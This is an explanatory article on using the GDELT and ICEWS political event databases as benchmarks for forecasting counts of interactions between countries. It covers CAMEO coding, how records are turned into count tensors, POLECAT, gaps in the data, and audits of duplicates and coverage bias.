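# GDELT and ICEWS as benchmarks for forecasting counts of international interactions

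## Events between countries as data: records, counts and forecasts

GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) and ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) are databases of political events that computer programs extract from news reports. Each entry records that one party did something to another on a certain date. Researchers add up the entries by week or month to count how often each country acted toward each other country. Since the mid-2010s, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have used these counts to test forecasting models by fitting a model to part of the data and measuring how well it predicts the rest. It is harder to say what a good score shows about the ability to forecast international relations, because that depends on what the counts measure.

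### One sentence, one record

*Bayesian Poisson Tensor Factorization for Inferring Multilateral Relations* (Schein, Blei, Paisley and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of an event record. From the news sentence "Turkish jets bombed targets in Syria", dated 25 December 2014, a program could extract the record (Turkey, Syria, Fight, 12/25/2014).

The record has a sender, a receiver, an action type and a date. Political scientists call it a dyadic event because it concerns a pair of countries, or dyad. A directed dyad keeps the order of the pair, so Turkey acting toward Syria is separate from Syria acting toward Turkey; an undirected dyad ignores the order. The record omits the number of aircraft, the damage, and whether the targets belonged to the Syrian government or to one of its enemies.

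In the raw databases, the sender or receiver is often a minister, a police force or a rebel group, with a country attached. International relations researchers commonly keep only the country, which leaves 249 possible actors in ICEWS and 223 in GDELT, by the count of Schein and colleagues. This simplification can mislead. In *Analyzing International Event Data*, Schrodt and Gerner (2000) plot Saudi Arabia's behavior toward the United States from 1979 to 1997 and find a very large hostile spike in 1996, caused by the bombing of the Khobar Towers, a housing complex for American airmen in Saudi Arabia. Their data set did not distinguish sub-state actors, so the bombing was recorded as a Saudi attack on the United States.

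### From records to counts

Researchers turn records into numbers by choosing a time step, often a month or a week, and counting the actions in each one. Here, $y_{ijat}$ is the number of actions of type $a$ that country $i$ took toward country $j$ during time step $t$. The table below shows invented counts for three invented countries, two action types and two months.

| Sender → receiver | Consult, January | Consult, February | Fight, January | Fight, February |
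|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia → Belmar | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Belmar → Arvia | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Arvia → Corda | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Corda → Arvia | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Belmar → Corda | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corda → Belmar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $i$ = Arvia, $j$ = Belmar, $a$ = Fight and $t$ = February, $y_{ijat}$ is 12. A table with any number of indices is called a tensor, and this one is a four-way tensor because each count has four indices. The tensor for these three countries has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 entries. The table shows 24 of them, omitting those where a country acts toward itself. Tensors of real data are far larger. Schein and colleagues built one from ICEWS for 1995 through 2012 with 249 senders, 249 receivers, 20 action types and 216 months, or 267,844,320 entries, nearly all of them zero.

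Building such a tensor requires several decisions, the most obvious of which is the length of the time step. Weekly counts give 52 observations a year for each dyad, and monthly counts give 12. Schrodt and Yonamine (2013), in *A Guide to Event Data*, report that the field has no firm rule for choosing the time step, and they cite studies whose findings depended on that choice.

Counts can also either separate or pool the two directions between a pair of countries. ICEWS's own monthly totals separate them, according to Lautenschlager's *ICEWS Events and Aggregations*, a guide from the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. *Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes* (2026) pools them, which in the invented table would give Arvia and Belmar 21 fights in February. In that study's ICEWS data, the imbalance between directions makes up only about 6.6% of all events,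 so pooling hides only a small difference. Some of the symmetry probably comes from the coding rules, which call for two records when an official of one country visits another, "make a visit" in one direction and "host a visit" in the other.

Some studies forecast something other than the number of events between two countries. *Tensor State Space-based Dynamic Multilayer Network Modeling* (2025) replaces each ICEWS count with a 1 if at least one event occurred and a 0 if none did, so twelve fights count the same as one. Two recent studies of GDELT drop the receiver and count events by place. *Forecasting Geopolitical Events with a Sparse Temporal Fusion Transformer and Gaussian Process* (2025) uses weekly counts for 97 provinces of the Middle East and 20 action types over 522 weeks. *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses 1,120 weekly series, one for each combination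 of 40 map regions, 7 sender countries and 4 action types. Models in these two studies forecast how much activity the news will report in a place, rather than what one country will do to another.

Most models of the counts start from the Poisson distribution, which gives a count $y$ the probability $\lambda^y e^{-\lambda}/y!$, where $\lambda$ is the mean. It describes how many events fall in a fixed period when they occur independently and at a constant average rate, and its variance equals its mean. Suppose a model sets $\lambda = 2$ for the number of times Arvia fights Belmar in February. The probability of a zero count is then about 14%, and the probability of a count of 12 is about one in 860,000. Counts for real dyads jump like that far too often for a single fixed rate to be plausible. The models therefore give each entry of the tensor its own mean, based on what they have learned about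 the sender, the receiver, the action type and the time.

### The twenty classes of action

Both databases take their action types from CAMEO, a coding scheme that political scientists at the University of Kansas developed for studying how third parties mediate conflicts. *The Creation of CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations)* (Gerner, Schrodt and colleagues, 2002) describes its design. CAMEO has twenty numbered top-level classes, which run from neutral statements through cooperation to conflict, and each class contains more specific actions. The Turkish air raid belongs to class 19, Fight, where *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) lists the use of aerial weapons as code 195. The code numbers are labels, although researchers often treat them as a scale.

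Researchers often reduce the twenty classes to four groups, which are verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. GDELT's name for this is the "quad count". ICEWS's version depends partly on each action type's intensity score, which runs from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). The table lists Lautenschlager's rules.

| CAMEO classes | Group in ICEWS |
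|---|---|
| 01 Make public statement, 02 Appeal, 03 Express intent to cooperate, 04 Consult, 05 Engage in diplomatic cooperation | Verbal cooperation if the intensity is positive, verbal conflict if it is negative |
| 06 Engage in material cooperation, 07 Provide aid, 08 Yield | Material cooperation |
| 09 Investigate, 10 Demand, 11 Disapprove, 12 Reject, 13 Threaten | Verbal cooperation if the intensity is positive, verbal conflict if it is negative |
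| 14 Protest, 15 Exhibit force posture (mobilizing troops, for example), 16 Reduce relations, 17 Coerce (which includes arrests and curfews), 18 Assault, 19 Fight, 20 Use unconventional mass violence | Material conflict |

A statement with an intensity of exactly zero falls into none of the four groups. The division between verbal and material events follows a distinction that Gerner and colleagues deliberately built into CAMEO, between announcing an action and carrying it out. A promise of aid belongs to class 03 and its delivery to class 07, because governments do not always keep their promises.

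The boundaries between verbal and material cooperation and conflict are conventions that differ between coding schemes. The Open Event Data Alliance's *PLOVER*, a scheme intended to replace CAMEO, classes reduced relations, such as sanctions, as verbal conflict, whereas ICEWS classes them as material conflict. PLOVER also splits CAMEO's Yield category between verbal and material cooperation, puts investigations under material cooperation, and drops public statements and appeals. Two data sets' counts of verbal conflict for the same pair of countries in the same month can therefore cover different kinds of events.

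The intensity score also ignores scale. Lautenschlager notes that killing a thousand people gets the same score as killing one. Counts partly compensate, because a massacre draws more news stories than a single murder and so tends to produce more records. But this also makes counts partly a measure of press attention. *Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes* finds that ICEWS events concentrate among countries with high GDP, a pattern that uneven news coverage would produce.

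### From newspaper clippings to machine coding

Political scientists were counting events between countries decades before GDELT, and two collections dominated the early work. Charles McClelland's World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) sorted events into 22 general categories. Its public version covers 1966 to 1977 and holds about 90,000 events, all from *The New York Times*. Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB) is larger, with about 350,000 international events from 1948 to 1978, and also draws on many regional sources. It places each event on a 16-step scale from cooperation to conflict.

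People read the articles and assigned the codes, and the work was slow and dull. Schrodt and Yonamine estimate that a human coder can sustain a pace of six to ten stories an hour. At $10 an hour, they estimate that coding 80,000 stories would cost $100,000 in wages, and that training and checking would at least double the total.

Much of this work aimed to provide early warning. Schrodt and Gerner recount that the US State Department experimented with event data in 1971 and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a large project on crisis forecasting later in the decade. Neither seems to have had much lasting effect on foreign policy. One reason Schrodt and Gerner report is that the projects did not coordinate with the analysts who were supposed to use the data. New global collections stopped in the 1980s.

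Computers revived the field in the late 1980s, when the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS) began matching the opening sentences of Reuters stories against dictionaries of actors and verb phrases. By about 2000, machine coding had replaced human coding in nearly all large projects. It also made the old categories easier to abandon, since a program could recode decades of news in minutes. Gerner and colleagues had grown frustrated with WEIS, which used one code for military engagement, whether the event was a shot at a border patrol or the strategic bombing of a city. WEIS also separated warnings from threats, though news sentences rarely make the difference clear. Their replacement, CAMEO, merged warnings with threats and divided violence into four classes.

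They then coded the same news about the Balkans, the eastern Mediterranean and West Africa under both schemes. Monthly counts in the four broad groups usually correlated above 0.90 between the two schemes, so the choice of scheme made little difference at that coarse level. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, because the same program read the same stories both times.

ICEWS grew out of a DARPA program to forecast instability, and Lockheed Martin released its event data publicly in early 2015. GDELT appeared in 2013 with records going back to 1979, and by 2015 it held more than a quarter of a billion events. The ICEWS feed ended on 11 April 2023, according to the notes for *icews*, a software package for downloading the data. The archive remains available and serves well enough as a benchmark, but it lacks the recent data needed to forecast the coming month.

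### Why anyone wants to forecast the counts

Most statistical studies of war use what Schrodt and Yonamine call structural data, such as population, regime type, alliances and trade. These change slowly, and researchers usually record them once a year. They can help explain why one pair of countries is more prone to war than another, but they are of little use to an official who wants to know whether a crisis will escalate next month, or whether a rebel group is about to step up its attacks on civilians. Answering such questions requires data that change as quickly as the crisis does.

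Schrodt and Gerner's coding of the Iraq–Kuwait crisis of 1990 shows the appeal of forecasting from event records. Iraq accuses Kuwait on 17 July, denounces its foreign minister on 23 July, issues a warning on 27 July and mobilizes troops by 31 July. Kuwait refuses Iraq's demands on 1 August, and Iraq invades on 2 August. These records look like an escalation that a model might have caught, but they also include Iraq's assurance to Egypt on 25 July that it would not attack. The invasion itself takes up a single record, while the denunciations and comments that followed from other governments take up many more.

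Machine-learning researchers use the data for other purposes. Schein and colleagues wanted to find groups of countries that were not labeled in the data, and one pattern their model found in GDELT matched the Six-Party Talks over North Korea's nuclear weapons. They used prediction to compare the model with its rivals. The counts are also useful because they are hard to model. There are millions of them, most are zero, and the rest vary sharply. *Poisson-Gamma Dynamical Systems with Time-varying Transition Dynamics* (2026) uses ICEWS as one of several test sets for a general model of count sequences, and evaluates the model on filling in missing time steps and predicting the last ones.

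The two interests sometimes overlap. *Poisson-response Tensor-on-Tensor Regression and Applications* (2026) predicts each period's ICEWS counts from those of the period before, and estimates how an action by one country toward another affects actions between any other pair. In the invented example, the model could estimate whether Arvia's attacks on Belmar make Corda more likely to send Belmar aid a month later, a question a political scientist might well ask. But political scientists care most about the few entries where something changes, such as the twelve fights in February, while a benchmark usually reports an average over a great many entries. A model can improve that average by predicting quiet dyads and routine meetings a little better, even if it fails to predict the war.

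## How GDELT and ICEWS turn news reports into records

An entry of 12 in a count tensor means that a program extracted twelve matching records from the news articles it processed. That number depends on which publishers supply the articles, how much of each article the program codes, which names and phrases its dictionaries contain, and when it merges two reports into one event. GDELT and ICEWS both use CAMEO's action classes but handle these steps differently, and GDELT's sources and methods have changed over the years.

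### GDELT codes the whole article

Kalev Leetaru, then at the University of Illinois, was GDELT's main author. In 2013, the research blog beSpacific described the new data set as more than 200 million events with locations. GDELT now draws on hundreds of thousands of broadcast, print and online sources in more than 100 languages, according to the GDELT Project. For the decades before 2013, it relies heavily on news agencies such as Agence France Presse and the Associated Press.

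Machine translation first converts foreign-language articles into English. An event coder then searches the text for actors and actions. GDELT launched with TABARI, which came from the same Kansas group as KEDS and, like KEDS, uses dictionaries of actors and verb phrases. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "threw weight behind", which a dictionary would map to diplomatic cooperation.

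If an article describes an event with a phrase the dictionary lacks, the event is not recorded. Halterman and colleagues found that the open-source CAMEO verb dictionaries, which other event data sets also use, had no pattern for carrying out a roadside bombing, despite work on them from 1993 to 2016. Word matching also has trouble with context, since an aid convoy and an armored column can both have "rolled into town". A missing phrase produces no records in any month, so a benchmark shows a permanent zero, which any model will predict easily.

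GDELT takes an actor's description from its dictionary rather than the reporter's wording. According to the GDELT Project's *GDELT Data Format Codebook* (2013), if an article calls a group "Radicalized terrorists" and the dictionary lists the group as insurgents, the record labels it as insurgents. GDELT assigns the country code using both the dictionary and the text, but the dictionary takes precedence, so a French minister visiting Moscow is coded as France.

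A separate program finds every place name in the article, works out which place each one refers to, and assigns the sender, the receiver and the action each the place mentioned nearest to it. These three locations can differ from one another and from the actors' countries. When the program can identify only a country, it fills in the coordinates of that country's center. Anyone who builds province-level counts from the coordinates alone will therefore add all events located only by country to the province that contains the center.

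GDELT then removes duplicates by comparing the fields of the records. Later reports that yield the same fields add to the existing event's mention count instead of creating a new record. But if one article describes a raid and another the arrests made during it, GDELT can record the same incident as two events with different action codes.

Three GDELT fields measure how much attention an event received. One counts every mention, including repeated mentions within one article, and the other two count sources and articles. The totals keep growing after the event, for instance when newspapers mark the anniversary of a bombing, but in 2013 the daily files contained only the first day's totals. The GDELT Project advises users to divide these numbers by the total volume of news in the period, because that volume changes.

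GDELT also records each event's average tone, which measures how negative or positive the wording is, from −100 to +100, across all the articles that mention the event. The intensity score, which GDELT calls the Goldstein score, is the same for a small riot and a large one, though their tone may differ. GDELT codes entire articles, including background about earlier events, so another field marks events from the opening paragraph, which tend to be the important ones.

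### ICEWS and its dictionary of people

ICEWS started from a much smaller collection. In slides on working with event data, Schrodt gives its early size as 25 news sources, 8 million stories and 26 million sentences, from which the program produced 3 million events. It coded only the first four sentences of each story, which left out most background paragraphs but also any real events reported further down.

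A program called BBN ACCENT codes the text for the public ICEWS data, according to Lautenschlager, Shellman and Ward in *ICEWS Event Aggregations*. It sorts actions into 312 types, including the twenty top-level classes. ICEWS's most distinctive part is its list of actors, which staff maintained by hand and updated as people changed jobs.

Each named actor has a set of text patterns, such as alternative spellings and titles, and a list of memberships with start and end dates. Lautenschlager shows the entry for Aung Min of Myanmar, who was minister of transportation from February 2003 to August 2012 and then joined the executive office. Memberships place the actor in sectors such as government, military or rebels. The sectors form a hierarchy, so a transport minister also belongs to the executive and to the government. Generic groups such as police or students have one entry each, and the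 coder attaches a country when it processes the sentence, so "police" near "Egypt" becomes Police (Egypt).

The dates in the dictionary can cause events to go missing from counts. Laurent Nkunda, a Congolese rebel leader, has an open-ended membership in a group called the CNDP, but the dictionary lists the CNDP as an armed group only from December 2006 to January 2009. Counts of events between government and dissidents therefore omit an event between the Congolese government and Nkunda in June 2004. Country counts can lose events in the same way, because an actor gets a nationality only through a membership. The staff worked around this by giving many politicians a permanent membership in their country's "elite", so that reports from before they took office would still count toward the country.

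If the ICEWS coder finds no target for an action, it enters "Unspecified Actor". This happens almost only with protests, whose target may be unknown or abstract. In GDELT, the target field may be blank.

*Getting Started with ICEWS in Python* shows the twenty columns of an ICEWS file. Each row gives the actors, their sectors and countries, the action, the intensity score, a story identifier, a sentence number, the publisher's name and the location from city up to country. Each ICEWS record therefore refers to one sentence in one story, whereas a GDELT record represents all the articles that mention the event. An ICEWS user can count how many different stories a month's records come from, and a GDELT user can weight each record by its coverage.

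### One sentence in both systems

Lautenschlager illustrates the ICEWS format with a negotiation in Rabat on 27 June 2001. Suppose a newspaper wrote, "Sheikh Khaled Al Jarrah Al Sabah of Kuwait held negotiations with King Muhammad VI in Rabat on Wednesday." The table shows roughly what GDELT and ICEWS would each store.

| | ICEWS | GDELT |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 June 2001 | 27 June 2001, plus the date GDELT added the record |
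| Sender | The sheikh's name, his sectors on that date, and Kuwait | His name if the dictionary lists him, otherwise "KUWAIT"; country code KWT |
| Receiver | The king's name, his sectors, and Morocco | The king's name; country code MAR |
| Action | "Engage in negotiation", code 046 | Code 046, top-level class 04, verbal cooperation |
| Score | Intensity 7.0 | Goldstein score 7.0 |
| Place | Rabat, Morocco | Rabat for the action, and the nearest place name for each actor |
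| Link to the news | Story identifier, sentence number, publisher | Numbers of mentions, sources and articles; average tone |

When a researcher keeps only countries, top-level classes and months, each of the two records adds one to the count of Consult events from Kuwait to Morocco in June 2001. The two databases disagree mostly because they find different events or count the same event a different number of times. The next section covers audits of these differences.

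### What each database covers

| | GDELT | ICEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1979 to the present | 1995 to April 2023 |
| Volume | More than 250 million records in the first version | 3 million events in the early collection |
| Updates | Daily from April 2013, every 15 minutes from February 2015 | Yearly files, then daily, then weekly |
| Country actors, as Schein and colleagues counted them | 223 | 249 |
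| Access | Free files and Google's BigQuery service | Free files on Harvard Dataverse, a research archive |
| Source articles | One web address per event from April 2013, every mention from February 2015 | Publisher and story identifier, without the text |

The number of country actors depends on what counts as a country. ICEWS's own country totals cover 28,056 directed pairs, which matches 168 countries each paired with the other 167. Schein and colleagues use 249 actors, which form 61,752 pairs. Most of the additional pairs involve small territories that rarely appear in the news, so the larger tensor mainly adds zeros.

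Neither database includes the news articles. Schrodt explains in slides on POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS, that US government users can see the source texts of both data sets, but intellectual property restrictions keep them out of the public archive. Outside researchers can therefore reuse the records but can't run a better coder over the same news. GDELT does provide web addresses for events it found from April 2013 onward, so researchers can read those articles if the pages still exist.

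### GDELT's sources keep growing

GDELT has far more records for recent years than for early ones. The compressed file for all of 1979 is 14.3 megabytes, while the file for March 2013 alone is 103.2 megabytes. Some of that growth may reflect an increase in world events, but much of it occurred because GDELT can process articles from more publishers.

The second version, which began on 19 February 2015, brought another jump. According to the GDELT Project, it translated 65 languages in real time, covering 98.4% of the non-English news the project monitored. The project had also spent months adding outlets from outside the West. The new version shortened the update cycle from a day to 15 minutes and added a table listing every mention of each event and when it was published. The first version kept only one article's address per event.

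The new version started without records from earlier years. The project promised to convert the records back to 1979 by late spring 2015, but *The Datasets of GDELT as of February 2016* (GDELT Project, 2016) still lists the event data as starting in February 2015, with the older years due by fall 2016. Studies that needed a long series had to use the first version or join the two. A joined series can show dozens of countries becoming more active in the same week of February 2015, for reasons unrelated to their governments' actions.

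ICEWS had no comparable break in its source material because it relied on a licensed collection of news stories, which is easier to keep stable than a growing list of websites. According to a post carried by the NYU Center for Data Science, the data appeared on Dataverse without an announcement late on Friday, 27 March 2015. The post's writer guessed that the whole ICEWS project had cost about as much as all US National Science Foundation research funding for international relations and comparative politics over the same years. The public could download daily updates from November 2018, but these stopped in late 2019 and resumed in May 2020 on a weekly schedule.

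### The end of ICEWS, and POLECAT

According to Schrodt's slides, POLECAT replaced ICEWS "as of April-2023", which matches the 11 April end date given in *icews*. The ICEWS archive remains on Dataverse, where the yearly and weekly files are now stored together.

Halterman and colleagues describe how POLECAT uses the PLOVER categories and replaces the dictionaries with trained classifiers. Filters first remove datelines, financial news, crime stories and articles that combine several topics. Another filter deletes sentences with negated verbs, so that a report that two countries did not sign a treaty isn't recorded as an agreement. For each event type, a small language model called DistilBERT then predicts whether the article reports such an event. The developers trained each classifier on a few hundred labeled examples. Because the classifiers tend to find too many events, POLECAT reports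 only cases that score above the 90th percentile.

A question-answering model then identifies who acted, toward whom, and where. The system looks up these names in Wikipedia and a gazetteer, and assigns political roles. It processes each article as one document, which prevents several sentences about the same event from producing several records, but it uses only the first 1,024 characters.

Halterman and colleagues illustrate this with a short article that reports a meeting between Barack Obama and Emmanuel Macron in Paris and, in the next sentence, a chemical attack on civilians in Aleppo. POLECAT's classifiers should detect both a Consult event and an Assault event. They also detect events that a reporter only implies. If police disperse a protest, someone must have mobilized them first, so POLECAT often records a mobilization where ICEWS, which needed an explicit mention, rarely did.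 Appending POLECAT's counts to ICEWS would therefore produce a sudden worldwide rise in recorded mobilizations in 2023.

The new series goes back only to 2018, although Halterman and colleagues planned for coverage from 2010. Schrodt attributes this to the price of the source articles and to computing time, which was about 16 hours for each week of news. At that speed, the eight missing years would take about nine months of continuous computing.

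The POLECAT database processes news in seven languages from more than a thousand sources, with new files posted every week, according to Scarborough's *POLECAT Documentation*. Researchers have started to build benchmarks from it. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) uses the records from January 2018 to July 2024. Most of these records do not concern a pair of actors, and removing those with no actor, or with one actor and no recipient, cuts the total from 2.23 million to about 556,000. Researchers who want to forecast the coming month from POLECAT should first check how recent its newest file is.

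### GDELT in 2025 and 2026

GDELT is still running, but its record has a gap in 2025. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, counted 1,665 consecutive missing files, one for every 15 minutes from the evening of 14 June to the early morning of 2 July. The files are from GDELT's Global Knowledge Graph, a companion data set that records the people, places, themes and tone of each article. The same 15-minute process produces the event files, so those days are worth checking in the event data too.

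Klimin suspects that a failure at Google's cloud service on 12 June caused the gap. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (2026) reports the same gap and states that GDELT has not documented the cause. Such a gap would remove more than half of June from a monthly series. A weekly series that starts on Mondays would have two empty weeks and two incomplete ones.

Klimin tried to fill the gap from web archives and recovered 281,620 articles, about 14% of the number expected from the surrounding weeks. The reconstruction is useful for studying what the news was about, but Klimin rules it out for exhaustive counts. The safest course for a forecasting benchmark is to mark the days as missing, because zeros would falsely indicate two weeks without interactions anywhere in the world.

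The GDELT Project seems to have shifted its focus away from the event database. In 2026, the front page of its blog showed posts about using AI models to analyze television news, government budgets and rare books, but none about that database. An undated post on newer word-count files calls the processes that run every 15 minutes "legacy workflows". The event data could continue for years, but a benchmark that needs live GDELT data depends on a system that its makers no longer write much about.

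### From records to a benchmark

Turning these records into a test for forecasting models requires several choices, each of which changes what the models must predict. *Read and Clean ICEWS Coded Event Data* (Cooley, 2018) provides code for the usual approach, which is to download the yearly files, keep a few columns, and count the records for each pair of countries on each date.

Reducing actors to countries is simple in both databases because each record has a country field for the sender and the receiver. However, this discards records where a country field is blank. The GDELT codebook gives the example of unidentified gunmen who storm a house and shoot twelve civilians. The article doesn't give either side's nationality, so both country fields are empty, even though the location field correctly contains Syria. Such reports are common in war zones, so a tensor of country pairs omits some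 of the violence in the most violent places. Counting events by location includes these records but doesn't show who acted toward whom.

Keeping sub-national actors avoids the Khobar Towers mistake, in which a bombing in Saudi Arabia counted as a Saudi attack on the United States. But it makes the tensor much larger and emptier. ICEWS actors can also belong to several sectors, so adding events by government officials to events by business figures double-counts the events of a minister who owns a company.

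A benchmark can also keep or drop events whose sender and receiver belong to the same country, such as police arresting protesters. ICEWS calculates many of its own totals from these events because it was built to warn of domestic instability. Schein and colleagues' tensor can also include them, since it pairs each of the 249 countries with all 249, including itself. If a benchmark keeps them, part of every score measures how well a model predicts domestic politics, and large countries whose newspapers publish a lot will contribute some of the highest counts. Studies of relations between countries usually have reason to drop them.

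The usual measure is the number of records, but Lautenschlager also lists the number of days in the month with at least one event, which can't exceed 31 and so dampens sudden bursts of coverage. GDELT users could also add up articles or mentions, but that would measure press interest more than the number of events. Action types can be grouped into the twenty top-level classes or the four broad groups. The full list of about 300 types is available too, but most pairs of countries would then have no events of most types in any given month.

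ICEWS published monthly totals and added weekly ones in 2015, while GDELT's files would allow time steps of 15 minutes. Shorter steps give a model more to learn from but leave more of the tensor empty. They also make dating errors matter more, because an event dated one day late usually stays in the same month but may move to a different week.

GDELT gives each event two dates, the day it happened and the day GDELT added the record. The daily files since April 2013 are organized by the second date, according to the University of North Texas's description of its archived copy. Counting the rows in a daily file therefore gives the number of events GDELT added that day, not the number that happened. Counting by event date fixes this but can let later knowledge into a forecasting test, because an article published today can add an event from the distant past. A training set for May 2014 downloaded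 in 2026 may contain events that no forecaster knew about in May 2014. Keeping only the records that GDELT had added by the forecast date prevents this.

Finally, the builder has to choose one version of the data. This is fairly easy with ICEWS, because its file names include the time of production. According to *ICEWS event data*, the 2013 file, produced on 13 March 2015, accounts for all 145,312 repeated event identifiers. Two studies that both use "ICEWS 1995 to 2013" can therefore get different counts if only one of them removed the repeats. GDELT offers several starting points, including a reduced version for 1979 to 2012 with 12 columns, described in Williamson (2013), *GDELT*. Its early daily files could also leave out the country code for South Sudan until late August 2013, two years after the country became independent. A model trained on those files might forecast almost no interactions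 for South Sudan, and its forecasts of zero would score well on test data with the same fault.

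## Audits: how well the records match events and each other

Errors in the event records carry over into a benchmark's counts. A record may describe an event that never happened, repeat an event already recorded, or name the wrong country or action, and some events are missing. Researchers have looked for these errors by comparing the databases with each other and with hand-coded collections, and by reading the news articles behind the records. Most of this work covers protests and violence within countries rather than interactions between them.

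### Protests in Latin America

The best-known audit, *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, *Science*, 2016), compared protest records in GDELT and ICEWS with two collections that relied on human readers, the Gold Standard Report and SPEED. For the Gold Standard Report, the MITRE Corporation coded protests by hand from local and international newswires in Latin America. SPEED, from the University of Illinois, combines human coding with software.

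Wang and colleagues used correlation to measure how closely the series rose and fell together, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Across Latin America, the average correlation with the Gold Standard Report was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS. The correlation between GDELT and ICEWS was slightly higher, at 0.317. GDELT's larger volume can't by itself explain these correlations, because doubling every count in a series leaves them unchanged. SPEED and GDELT both recorded a protest on the same day 17.2% of the time, and SPEED and ICEWS 10.3%.

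Agreement improved when they moved from daily to weekly or monthly counts. Part of the reason is dating, since two databases that place the same march one day apart disagree on both days but usually agree on the week. Adding up days also cancels random errors. Suppose each series consists of a shared signal with variance $V$ plus its own independent noise with variance $N$. The correlation between the two series is then

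$$r = \frac{V}{V+N}.$$

If $r$ is 0.3 for daily counts, the noise has about 2.3 times the variance of the signal. Summing the counts over a week in which the true level of protest holds steady multiplies the signal's variance by 49 and the noise's by only seven, so the weekly correlation would be about 0.75. Real series gain less, because protest levels change within a week and many errors recur from day to day, such as those caused by a phrase missing from a dictionary.

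Large upticks raise the correlation between the two databases by raising $V$. In quiet months, most of the variation in both series is noise, but when protests surged in Venezuela in January 2014, both databases showed the surge clearly. They also agreed better on countries that the Western press covers more, such as Brazil.

GDELT lists the web addresses of its source articles, which allowed a more direct check. Wang and colleagues took 431,549 protest records up to July 2014 and found working links for 344,481. Filtering by keyword and date and removing duplicates left 113,932 distinct events that looked like protests at the reported time. A trained classifier labeled 49.5% of these as actual protests, and a hand check of 1,000 records gave a similar result. They reported that 21% of the valid links pointed to a true protest. The 21% is probably a share of distinct links, since half of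 113,932 is only about 16% of the 344,481 records.

About 80% of the keyword-filtered ICEWS events were protests, and fewer than 20% of the recorded ICEWS events were duplicates. The fair comparison for the 80% is GDELT's 49.5%, because both figures describe filtered records. ICEWS is still well ahead, but by less than a comparison with GDELT's 21% suggests.

### Duplicates and false positives

In 2013, the political scientist Michael Ward and five colleagues compared the two databases in a manuscript, *Comparing GDELT and ICEWS Event Data*. They examined protests in Egypt and Turkey and fighting in Syria, all in 2011 and 2012. Ward wrote in *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison*, a post on the group's blog, Predictive Heuristics, that GDELT overstated the number of events by a substantial margin and ICEWS missed some.

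Ward attributed the difference to the projects' goals. ICEWS was meant to be a chronology of what happened, and its event totals stayed fairly stable as the number of stories grew. GDELT was meant to be a comprehensive catalogue of media stories about events, so its totals grew with the media. Ward also reported that trained human coders accepted about 75% of the events ICEWS identified. That figure doesn't measure how many events the program missed.

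The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested GDELT more harshly when it was choosing data for a conflict-warning system. In *Dynamic Global Conflict Risk Index*, Halkia, Ferri and colleagues (2019) read the articles behind 8,668 GDELT records of violence (CAMEO classes 18 to 20) from eight countries and the Marshall Islands, a control where the team expected to find no violence. Nearly 70% of the records were duplicates. In total, 114 records (1.33%) clearly described violence in the right place and month, and 54% of those had the wrong action code.

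None of GDELT's 681 records for Jordan in January 2019 were usable, nor were any of its 12 for the Marshall Islands. Some records for Jordan and Chad came from articles, typically about the United States, by or about people with those names. But the standard was strict. Another 288 records were possibly usable, and a second report of a real battle counted as a duplicate even if the program had coded it correctly. Many more than 1.33% of the records may therefore trace back to real violence.

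*Event data in forecasting models* (Schrodt, 2015) shows with a short calculation that more news sources can make the problem worse. A person who reads twenty articles about a car bombing reconciles them into one event, but a program codes each article separately, and a newspaper's small edits to an agency story can change the code. The usual remedy is a "One-A-Day" filter, which keeps one record per day for each combination of sender, receiver and action type. Suppose the program codes each article correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of at least one correct record from $n$ articles is then $1 - 0.2^n$, and the expected number of wrong codings is $0.2n$.

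| Articles about one incident | Chance of at least one correct record | Expected wrong codings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 0.6 |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 2 |
| 50 | More than 99.9% | 10 |

When fifty articles cover the same event and the program codes four in five correctly, the filter merges the roughly forty correct codings into one record, but as many as ten wrong ones survive if they differ from one another. Most of the records left for that day are then false. After the first few articles, further sources keep adding errors but add almost no correct records.

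ICEWS seems to have filtered out very few duplicates. According to its documentation, as quoted by Schrodt, the same story can count again when a different publisher prints it, and accidental duplicates increased from around April 2014, after a change in processing. If a benchmark uses the years before 2014 for training and the years after it for testing, that change falls between the two sets.

### Coverage and events

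A database can also misrepresent the world without any coding mistakes, because reporters cover some events heavily and ignore others. GDELT and ICEWS start from news and extract events. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) instead starts from disasters and terrorist attacks listed in three existing databases and uses a language model to link news articles to them. Most of these events had very little coverage and some had none, while a small number had a great deal.

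Schrodt expects sensational violence and routine, easily covered events such as meetings and press conferences to get steady attention. Protracted negotiations and low-level fighting get much less consistent coverage, although they may matter more to a forecaster.

Halkia and colleagues compare GDELT with ACLED (the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project), a researcher-coded dataset of political violence, and give examples of both over- and under-reporting in GDELT. GDELT's records for Sudan peaked in March 2009, when the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for President Omar al-Bashir. ACLED shows no peak that month. In November 2014, ACLED recorded a major peak in Libya, where battles killed nearly 400 people in three weeks, but neither GDELT nor ICEWS showed an increase.

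When the Libyan uprising began in February 2011, GDELT's counts reached record highs in all four groups of actions, including both kinds of cooperation. Verbal cooperation rose the most, as diplomats discussed the crisis. The country's breakdown was visible only in the share of records that described conflict.

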